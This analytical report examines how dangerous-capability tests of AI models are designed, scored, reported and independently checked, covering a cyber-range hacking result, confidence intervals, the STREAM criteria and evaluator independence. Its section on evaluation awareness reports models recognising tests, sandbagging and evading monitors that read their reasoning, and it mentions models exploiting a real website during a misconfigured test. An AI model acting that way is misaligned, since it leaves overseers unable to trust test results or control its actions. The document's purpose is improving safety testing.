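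The other two types are absolute, meaning they compare the model with a level of danger instead of with another model. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a step that stops most attackers, and testers check whether the model gets people past it. If novices using the model still perform well below expert level on the key laboratory tasks, the bottleneck probably remains. The assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks. It can mislead if the experts picked the wrong step, or if an attacker could combine two models that each fail alone.

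A threat simulation assessment runs a large part of the attack from start to finish, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts, so testers don't have to guess which step is the bottleneck. In biology, this can mean an uplift study that covers the core steps in sequence. This is the most realistic type of assessment, but it can overstate the risk because the organisers supply a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. It can also understate the risk, since a study with few volunteers can miss a real effect.

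Developers often use the three types in that order, moving to a slower one when a faster one can't rule out danger. This saves work, but an error at the first step can keep a dangerous model from reaching the second. The conditions of the quick benchmark runs therefore matter more than they seem to.

The Forum calls an assessment valid when its tests measure the capability they are meant to measure and give reliable evidence about risk. To make assessments valid, it recommends prompting the compared models in the same way, checking training data for test questions, distinguishing inability from refusal, and repeating runs with varied prompts. It also recommends benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, since a test that every model passes can't reveal differences between them. It admits that developers often do too little to check validity, and that they run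 and score the same benchmark inconsistently.

The report covers much of what a standard would need but sets no requirements. It gives no minimum number of runs, minimum computing budget or size for the safety margin. Developers may adapt its methods, and it accepts that any method that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions "may be equally valid". A developer could ignore its good advice and give a model one attempt and no tools without breaking a rule. The Forum also does not specify when a capability becomes worrying enough to call for more safeguards.

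Preregistration means writing down the method and scoring rules before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result. The Forum sees the benefit but says the practice is sometimes undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in their design only once testing has begun. A standard could require a plan in advance but let testers depart from it, as long as they report each change and the reason.

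### The Zero Energy result

The British institute's latest hacking test shows why a test's conditions should be reported with its score. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted weak path for models to find.

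The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute qualified these results: the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error had given the models more starting access than intended.

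Even so, the result is strong evidence of capability. Nobody had left a route for the models to find, they worked without human help, and success in every completed run rules out luck. The test also exposed a difference between models that easier tests had nearly hidden. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, reports average success rates on simulated network attacks of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

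Each condition of a test limits what can be concluded from the result. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that its results, obtained with safeguards off, don't show that a customer could get the same results from the public product. The institute also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The lack of defenders may matter even more. Zero Energy didn't require the models to stay hidden, but a security team would have had a median of more than 15 hours to notice the intruder. The models had become much better at getting in, but in the same assessment Irregular measured almost no improvement on evasion tasks, with success at 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

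The setup error is the hardest condition to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes it as a head start. Unless the test is repeated from the intended starting point, nobody can tell how many of the 12 runs depended on that head start. The institute was right to publish the error, and a standard should require testers to report any such departure from the plan. For a result that supports a "Critical" rating, the standard could also require a corrected rerun, which would be cheap at $168 a time.

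All twelve runs used one network, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) cautions that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to others. The Zero Energy evidence covers an undefended network with extra starting access, not a monitored one. Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened" targets. The two findings don't have to conflict, because the testers built different targets and had no shared definition of "hardened". The institute had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so the result can't show whether other developers' models are ahead or behind.

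### When a model recognises the test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it gives signs of knowing it is in a test, typically by remarking in its written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more of these signs. It also reported that, in some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The second finding makes the first harder to interpret, because testers mostly look for awareness in that reasoning.

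A model's awareness that it is being tested most weakens reassuring results. The model may behave well only because it has recognised the test, or it may sandbag, deliberately underperforming on a capability test. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum thought that sandbagging without being told to did not yet appear to be a significant risk, but it was judging much weaker models. Awareness matters less for Zero Energy, because a model that breaks in every time is unlikely to be hiding its ability.

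A model's mistaken belief that it is being tested can also be dangerous. In July 2026, a configuration error in a test run by Irregular let OpenAI's models reach the public internet. CyberScoop reported that the models exploited a real website while believing they were still in the test. A model that treats every target as simulated may take less care than if it knew the target was real.

A standard could require developers to report how often a model showed awareness of being tested, how they checked for it, and the results with and without the runs where it appeared. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10 of 1,000 runs, a rate of 1%. If its output mentioned being tested in 400 of those runs, and it did nothing harmful in any of them, the rate in the other 600 is 1.7%, which is probably closer to the rate in real use. Even that figure could be too low, since a model can recognise a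 test without mentioning it.

A standard shouldn't depend on written reasoning alone. It could ask testers to repeat important tests in more realistic settings, with ordinary files and tools, to see whether the behaviour changes. For sandbagging, the Forum mentions cross-checking a model's answers, and it treats an unexpectedly low score as a reason to test further. None of these measures can prove that a model was unaware it was being tested. If a developer's case for release rests mainly on good behaviour in tests, a standard could require separate evidence, such as monitoring that would catch bad behaviour in use.

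### One protocol, or the best each model can do

A fixed protocol gives every model the same prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts. Outsiders can then repeat the test, and a change in score from one year to the next reflects a change in the models. Without a fixed protocol, a score can change when the model has not, as when Sol's nearly tripled in July, and a developer that improved its prompting could appear to have improved its model.

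The drawback of a fixed protocol, as with shared prompts, is that its results partly reflect how well each model suits it. The protocol also becomes outdated as models change. For example, a setup that discards a model's reasoning puts models trained to rely on that reasoning at a disadvantage, and such models may be becoming more common.

The alternative is to let each team elicit the best performance it can. This gives a better estimate of the worst case but makes the results hard to compare. One developer may spend a month on prompts and retraining while another spends two days, and both will call it their best effort. The second will probably report the lower score, so a rule that required only "best available elicitation" would reward the developer that tried less.

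The two methods suit different decisions, which is a good reason to require both. The fixed protocol would be used to compare models and follow trends, and the threshold decision would use whichever result was higher. ARC Prize already publishes scores from both kinds of setup for GPT-6 Astra, and they differ by 37 points. A gap that large in a test of dangerous capabilities would show that the fixed protocol needed updating and that its older scores were probably too low.

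The best-effort run would still need some rules. At a minimum, the model should get the settings that the developer uses in its own products, a rule that would have caught the problem with Sol. The developer could also report how much work went into elicitation and whether scores were still rising when it stopped. If the threshold is 50 problems solved, a model that solves 40 after several rounds of changes that didn't raise its score is probably below the threshold. If the last round raised the score from 32 to 40, the developer stopped too soon.

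The extra cost of running an automated test in two setups is modest. GPT-6 Astra's best runs on the two ARC-AGI-3 setups cost about $45,000 in total. The Frontier Model Forum calls trials with human volunteers extremely resource intensive and suggests running them periodically, to measure the general level of risk, instead of for every new model. Few developers could afford to run each trial twice, so a standard would have to settle for one design for these trials, with the volunteers trained to get as much from the model as the attacker in the threat model could.

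## Scoring and reporting results so that outsiders can check them

Two testers who match every condition can still get different scores from the same model. Each test uses a limited set of questions, and a model's answers vary from run to run. A reporting standard must therefore require testers to report how uncertain each score is.

### How far a score could be off

The basic measure of uncertainty in a pass rate is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For a pass rate *p* on *n* questions, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If a model solves 62 of 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or 4.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. In this example, the interval is 62% plus or minus about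 10 points.

If a second model solves 55 of 100 questions, it trails the first by 7 points. The standard error of that gap is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard errors, which is also 7 points, so the margin of error is about 14. The test therefore does not show which model is better. With 400 questions and the same percentage scores, the margin would fall just below 7. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 7-point gap needs about 770 questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, when evaluators choose a benchmark.

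If both models answered the same questions, an outsider can compare them more precisely by looking at each question instead of the totals. If the first model solved 8 questions that the second missed, and missed only 1 that the second solved, the gap is still 7 points, but the margin of error shrinks to about 6, and the first model is probably better. If the counts were 25 and 18, the margin would be 13, and the test would again fail to show which model is better. The totals of 62 and 55 fit both cases, so outsiders need the results for each question to tell them apart.

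These formulas assume that the questions are unrelated. Five questions about one experiment provide less information than five about different experiments, because a model that understands the experiment tends to get them all right. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. With 20 groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 1.73, and the margin on the 7-point gap grows from 14 to 24 points.

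The correction could change the decision about Developer B in the opening example. Its model solved 40 of 100 problems, and the threshold was 50. The simple formula gives a range of 30.4 to 49.6, just below the threshold. If the problems came in groups like those above, the range would be about 23 to 57, and the true score could be over the threshold. A standard could require developers to compare the top of the range, rather than the score, with the threshold, which would also give them a reason to use more problems.

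Adding questions to a test does not correct grading errors. If a grader rejects one correct answer in ten, a model that solved 54 problems is credited with about 49, and the developer reports a result below the threshold. AI models now grade many open-ended tests, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that these graders favour answers from their own model family. The international network calls for checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

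### Repeated attempts and clean runs

Extra attempts raise a score. A 10% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, so a report has to include the number of attempts and whether one success counted as a pass.

The attempts may not be independent. On a test of 100 problems, one model might have a 10% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves the same 10 and never solves the rest. Both average 10% on a single try. After ten tries at each problem, the first has solved about 65 problems and the second still has 10. Reporting how often a model solved each problem would distinguish the two.

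Reporting the number of runs matters even more when a model never succeeds. If a model fails an attack ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). Ten failed runs are therefore weak evidence of safety for a harm severe enough to appear in a safety framework. Getting the upper limit below 1% takes 299 consecutive failures. When every run fails, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives the approximate upper limit.

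A small number of runs can show that a model has a dangerous capability more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the Zero Energy network, which implies a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

The simple standard error formula wrongly gives zero when a model always fails or always succeeds, so a standard should name a method that works at these extremes. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It gives an interval of 74% to 89% for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. These figures match the Wilson interval, which still gives a sensible range at 0 or 100%.

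Trials with volunteers have the widest margins of error, because each person counts as one result. Suppose 8 of 20 volunteers succeed with the model and 4 of 20 succeed with web search alone. The uplift is 20 percentage points, give or take 28. A trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Readers therefore learn very little if a developer runs the smaller trial and reports "no significant uplift".

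### NIST's guidance on statistics

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, addresses a confusion behind many reported scores. A score can measure how well a model does on the particular test items, or estimate how well it would do on the wider range of similar items. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

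The simple standard error suits generalized accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark. It overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed and only the model's answers vary. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to say that they differ on similar questions. Safety decisions nearly always depend on generalized accuracy, since an attacker will not ask the questions in the test. Running the same questions again makes the estimate more precise, but only new questions reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of questions.

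NIST also demonstrates a statistical method called a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates language models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. NIST used it on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It often gave narrower uncertainty ranges than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also revealed differences that averages hide. For example, the models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. A model tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but its answers to the same fallacy question varied more, so extra attempts would raise its score more on the fallacy tasks.

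On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty that question writers assigned to a question was only weakly related to its difficulty for the models. A developer that calls its test "expert level" because experts wrote it may be wrong about how hard the test is for a model.

NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers everything from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) sets out several of the draft's reporting practices. Evaluators should account for variation in both the model's answers and the choice of questions, consider publishing results for each item beside the totals, and qualify their claims. The draft also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did in a test, as an emerging practice. It warns that the statistics may miss variation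 from other sources, such as the prompt's format. A narrow confidence interval can therefore understate the uncertainty if the tester tried only one prompt.

The draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. They tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally.

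They call their findings preliminary, but the argument is strong for dangerous capabilities. The reason is slightly different from the one they stress, which is that businesses want to know if an agent will fail unexpectedly. Safety testers want to know if a model that usually fails will occasionally succeed, and a single run is a poor way to find out.

NIST has since turned to trials with people. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for superintelligence, announced a draft on uplift in November. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Both this draft and AI 800-2 are voluntary.

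### STREAM's 28 criteria

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, turns many of these recommendations into criteria that an outsider can use to mark a report. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Its eight authors include staff of METR, SecureBio, the research organisation GovAI and Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had used to analyse developers' reports on weapons-related tests.

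| Group | Criteria | What the report should tell readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would rule a danger in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, the source of the answer key, and how graders worked |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards and elicitation methods |
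| Model performance | 3 | Summary statistics, uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. For example, a test graded by people has different requirements from one graded by a model. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20 of the 28.

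Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report earns 1 point for meeting the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. Information published elsewhere does not count, even in the paper that introduced the benchmark, because readers should find the evidence in one place. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

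STREAM asks in a few places for more than a reader needs to check a result. For example, it asks developers to predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it, which would help others prepare. The criteria on review time and disagreement matter more for trust. They require a developer to say how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether staff disagreed about what the results meant. McCaslin and colleagues note that some teams have had only days or hours.

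STREAM illustrates each criterion with invented excerpts from a model report. In one example, the developer registers a threshold with an outside body before testing. A score below 60%, the level that science undergraduates reach, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has the skill, and would call for more tests. This is clearer than a bare pass mark because readers can see how much evidence each outcome would provide.

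In another example, the model averages 47.3% in the standard setup and 52.6% with extra scaffolding. With a larger computing budget as well, and the best of five answers counted, it reaches 63.7%. If these were results on the test with the 60% threshold, the first two would rule out the danger and the third would not. A developer that published only the standard result would mislead readers, even though the figure was accurate.

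The examples also have weaknesses. One gives a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5% from ten runs, which is about what variation between runs alone would produce. The interval therefore describes what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on that fixed set of questions. If the test had 48 questions, as in another example, the margin for similar questions could be as large as 14 points instead of 5. In a third example, three experts regrade 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the automated ones. This shows that the automated grader puts answers in roughly the right order, but the correlation would be just as high if the grader scored every answer ten points too low. A standard should therefore also require the average difference between human and automated scores.

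### Marking a report

Developer B tested its model far more thoroughly than Developer A, so its results are a fair test of the criteria. Suppose its system card contained exactly the information in the opening example.

| Criterion | What B reported | Mark | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of questions | 100 | 1 | Nothing, if this was the whole test |
| Scores that rule a danger in or out | Threshold of 50 | 0.5 | Why 50 is the right line |
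| Model version | None | 0 | Whether B tested the model it released |
| Elicitation methods | 20 attempts, two kinds of tools, expert prompts | 0 | Whether B used a scaffold |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | None | 0 | The margin of about 10 points either way, and how often B ran the test |
| Human comparison | None | 0 | A baseline, or a reason for leaving it out |

B scores zero for elicitation because STREAM's minimum includes saying whether the tester used any scaffolding, and B did not say. The mark looks harsh, since B disclosed more than many readers would expect, but one sentence about scaffolding would raise it to a half. B could also fill most of the other gaps with a sentence or two each, provided it had done the work. If B never compared its model with people, it would have to explain why and offer another way to interpret the score.

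Some of STREAM's criteria are easy to meet. When a developer alters someone else's test, as OpenAI did with ProtocolQA, STREAM requires it only to acknowledge the change and briefly justify it. OpenAI's report on its o1 model shows why developers should publish results with and without safeguards. In two chemical and biological tests, the version with safeguards scored higher. Removing the safeguards may have damaged the model's abilities, and a reader given only the score without safeguards would have underestimated the danger.

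McCaslin and colleagues write that model reports frequently omit basic details of method, and cite three earlier works on the problem. Some reports describe a model as better than the average human without specifying which humans. To test whether different people would grade a report the same way, the researchers had five people apply a near-final version of STREAM to two recent model reports, then clarified its wording. The graded report they published is invented, so it demonstrates the method but is not evidence of how well developers do.

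Marks are an imperfect measure of a report even when graders agree. Several requirements apply only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored one. A developer that changed how it weighted the questions and never mentioned it could still get full marks for scoring. All criteria also count equally toward the total, so a report that omits the number of runs loses no more than one that omits staff disagreements, though the first omission can make the main result impossible to interpret.

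STREAM's first version does not fully cover uplift studies. It refers their designers to CONSORT, the guidelines for reporting clinical trials, and advises them to disclose how they chose the task. Other templates may have a wider scope. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026), lists release speed and demands on an organisation's resources among the outcomes that documentation can affect. Developers care about both, which is a reason to keep the required fields few and specific.

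### What to publish and what to hold back

Full disclosure can be dangerous because an attacker could use a detailed account of a weapons test to learn which steps matter and how to get a model's help with them. Published questions can also leak into training data. Developers sometimes want to protect their methods from competitors as well, and outsiders cannot easily tell which of these reasons led a developer to withhold details.

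Most of the statistics in this section are safe to publish, because an attacker learns almost nothing from the number of questions, the number of attempts or a confidence interval. A standard can therefore require these figures and limit arguments about secrecy to the questions themselves, the answers, transcripts and methods for defeating safeguards.

Results for each question are harder to publish safely. Outsiders can use them to make the paired comparison and correct for related questions, but a list by topic could show attackers where the model is most useful. A developer could instead publish a code number for each question, a code for its group and the model's result on each run. Outsiders could then redo the calculations without learning what any question was about.

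STREAM's sample question shows that a summary with stated omissions can still be informative. The question asks how to enhance a characteristic of a dangerous pathogen, with both the characteristic and the pathogen blacked out. The answer is almost entirely redacted, but the report gives the approximate length of the missing passages and places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see that the test requires a long technical answer without learning how to write one.

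When even a summary would expose sensitive details, STREAM allows the developer to share them privately with an independent party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report. The developer then loses no marks for omitting the details. The reviewer should state what it saw and what it checked. "We received the elicitation methods" is much weaker than "we reran 20 questions with these methods and got similar scores", though both could be presented as outside review.

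ISED's guide divides the audience into the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix the problems. Trusted bodies and developers might receive jailbreak methods, while the public gets a high-level description. If a set of questions is dangerous, the guide suggests publishing how the evaluators created and validated it, perhaps with harmless synthetic examples. NIST (2026) lists agreements that already give CAISI, one such trusted body, privileged access to models before and after release and provide for confidential sharing of evaluation results.

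These arrangements still require outsiders to trust the few people who can read a private annex, because only those people can find errors in it. Mistakes in test materials are common enough to worry about. The Princeton group found grading errors in a customer service benchmark, and when it used a verified subset of the tasks, the models' measured ability to predict their own failures improved in almost every case. Outsiders could find those errors because they had access to the benchmark. A secret test about weapons needs reviewers with the time and expertise to look for similar errors, and a standard could require at least two independent reviews of the answer key.

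To protect test questions, ISED recommends keeping some hidden and comparing scores on the public and hidden sets. If a model solves 80% of 200 public questions and 60% of 200 hidden ones, the 20-point gap, with a margin of error of about 9 points, is too large to attribute to chance. If the testers divided the questions at random, leakage is the likely explanation, and the hidden score is the one to use. ISED warns that a small hidden set offers limited protection, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar training material.

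For this to work, someone other than the developer has to hold the hidden questions. NIST has started to do this. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. It began with image analysis, but the same arrangement could serve for tests of weapons or hacking capabilities. The hidden questions would still need replacing over time, because a developer that submits many models can learn from the scores alone which changes help.

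## Who carries out the tests, and what makes them independent

Keeping questions secret protects a test only if the people who hold them have no reason to favour the developer. This is hard to arrange because the people who know a model best usually work for the company that built it. Anyone else needs the company's permission to test more than the public version.

### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | Expertise | Incentives |
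| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | The model at every stage of training, its internal workings, and records of how staff use it | Knows the model best, but may lack specialists in weapons or disease | A worrying result can delay a release or require costly safeguards |
| A rival developer | Roughly what a customer gets, perhaps with some filters relaxed | Runs similar tests on its own models | Gains if the other company looks bad, but may be tested in return |
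| A private outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to | Often deep in one or two fields | Wants the developer to invite it back |
| A government institute | Whatever the developer agrees to, unless a law compels more | Can draw on security agencies and classified knowledge | Has no product to sell, but its government may want domestic companies to succeed |

The main difficulty for outside evaluators is access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They add that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

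With the lowest level of access, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers. A tester with more access may get a version without safeguards, inspect the model's internal workings, or train it further. The level of access affects how strongly a low score suggests that the model lacks a skill. For example, if a little extra training makes the score jump, the model probably already had the skill.

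Evaluators can also design a test without controlling the resources needed to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over what a test measures from authority over the computing, data, funding and model access it needs. In the 12 African evaluation projects the paper studied, groups that controlled only what the test measured achieved at most partial independence. The sample is small, and the projects did not test frontier models for catastrophic risks, but an evaluator that writes excellent biology questions has the same problem if it can't rerun them without a developer's consent.

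The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors that the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, since the AI Security Institute published its own results on the Astra models. But selection can bias the evidence even when every evaluator is honest. For example, five evaluators with different methods might score the same model at 38, 43, 48, 53 and 58, when the danger threshold is 50. A developer that hired whichever evaluator has tended to report the lowest scores would get an honest report of 38. An industry authority that certified evaluators could exclude incompetent ones, but the bias would remain as long as developers chose among those certified.

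### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models. These tests focus on whether a model behaves as its developers intend, more than on what it can do. Each company gave the other access through its ordinary developer API and relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests. Both published their results in August.

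Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine human oversight. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. Every model from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy.

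OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They did very well when a user's instructions conflicted with those of the business deploying the model, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Without web browsing, they declined to answer up to 70% of hard factual questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of these questions but also gave more wrong answers.

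A company has little reason to exaggerate a rival's strengths, so the most persuasive results are those that favour the rival, such as Anthropic's assessment of o3. The exercise also showed that competitors could agree on terms, relax safeguards for each other and publish unflattering results about their own products.

However, customers could already use these models, so the results could not affect the decision to release them. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. The comparison was also uneven, because each company had used its own tests while developing its own models and knew better how to set those models up. The exercise did not test whether any model had crossed a threshold for weapons or hacking.

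Regular cross-testing might also lead two rivals to go easy on each other, even without agreeing to, because a company that published a harsh report one year could expect one in return the next. Having a third party choose the tests would reduce this risk.

### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

A third-party assessment is an evaluation or review by an organisation other than the developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions: confirming the developer's work, testing the model by other methods ("robustness"), and adding expertise or staff ("supplementation"). Developer B's result from the opening example, 40 problems solved against a threshold of 50, shows how much the assessor's work can vary.

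| Type of assessment | What an outsider would do with B's result | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replication (confirmation) | Rerun the 100 problems with the same prompts and scoring | A badly chosen test |
| Methodology review (confirmation) | Check whether fixing laboratory procedures is a good measure of the ability to make a weapon | Errors made while running the test |
| Holistic review (confirmation) | Check whether the evidence supports "no serious biological risk" | Safeguards that work differently in practice than on paper |
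| Open-ended assessment (robustness) | Test the same danger with its own methods | Risks outside its field |
| Adversarial testing (robustness) | Try to get past B's safeguards | Attacks that nobody on the team thinks of |
| Supplementation | Help B to write or run the test | Flaws in its own work, because nobody is checking it |

An outsider who does supplementation is a useful specialist contractor but not a check on the developer. When a developer thanks "third-party experts" in a system card, the phrase could refer to any row of this table, so a standard should require the developer to specify in the card which kind of assessment took place.

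The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, when the developer relies on a new kind of safeguard, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For models far from any threshold, it suggests targeted confirmation may be enough. It also advises assessors who can't repeat everything to focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

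This advice saves scarce effort, but it relies on the developer's own tests to determine how close the model is to being dangerous. In the opening example, Developer B would get the closer inspection because of its higher score, and Developer A might get only a brief one, even though A's test was the weak one. A standard could avoid this by having an outsider check the quality of the first test before anyone uses its score to decide how much more checking to do.

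The developer also decides whether to bring in an assessor, which one, when and for how long. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that assessors have independent judgement and "appropriate access", but says they should get only the minimum information they need. For open-ended assessment, it accepts the developer's own employees if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. It sets no conditions on who pays, doesn't guarantee assessors a right to publish, and doesn't require developers to respond to the assessors' findings. The Forum describes its report as an account of current and emerging practice, and says outside assessments complement internal safety work but don't replace it.

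### AEF-1's conditions for independence

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations separate from the Frontier Model Forum, published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. Transluce, a non-profit that works on AI oversight, founded and chairs the forum, whose other founding members include METR, RAND and SecureBio.

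AEF-1 includes a checklist, so a reader can see how an evaluator answered each question. Its conditions cover four main subjects. SecureBio's published principles show how one member applies them.

Adan and colleagues explain that AEF-1 requires evaluators to at least be able to ask the model any questions they like. Ideally, they can also study its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. SecureBio requests a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received and, if it thinks the access was inadequate, says so in its public report.

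A developer may not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, though this doesn't rule out all payment. SecureBio, which has adopted AEF-1, asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no payment for others. It never lets funding depend on the results, and it discloses whether it received any.

AEF-1 relies mainly on disclosure to address conflicts of interest. The checklist includes a question on whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Evaluators must also disclose any equity stake that a competitor holds in their organisation.

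When it publishes, the evaluator controls the scope, the methods and how it presents the results. SecureBio lets the developer read a report in advance and identify confidential business information, but not remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote a favourable sentence out of context.

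SecureBio keeps a hidden question set of the kind ISED recommends. For the other private questions it runs for developers, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary scores, so that a company can't tune its model to particular tasks.

### The gaps in AEF-1

In late 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 members belong to a much larger group of organisations that grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. The paper also argued that these members have close ties to the AI industry, including staff who move back and forth between the two. People involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1, the evaluators' rules, which Bak-Coleman then criticised in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

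The clearest gap concerns recent employment. The checklist question covers staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a competitor, so an evaluator can answer "no" about someone who left the company last month, just finished a consulting contract with it or is considering a job offer from it. As examples, Bak-Coleman cites a former OpenAI employee who later contributed to a METR report covering OpenAI, and an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing that company. Scientific journals routinely cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

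AEF-1 partly addresses this, because it also requires evaluators to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A careful evaluator would count a pending job offer as one. METR did disclose the job talks in its Anthropic assessment, in the section that Bak-Coleman links to. But he reports that the completed checklist did not show the former OpenAI employee's recent employment there. The general requirement lets the person with the conflict decide what counts. A question about the last four years would be easy to answer and check.

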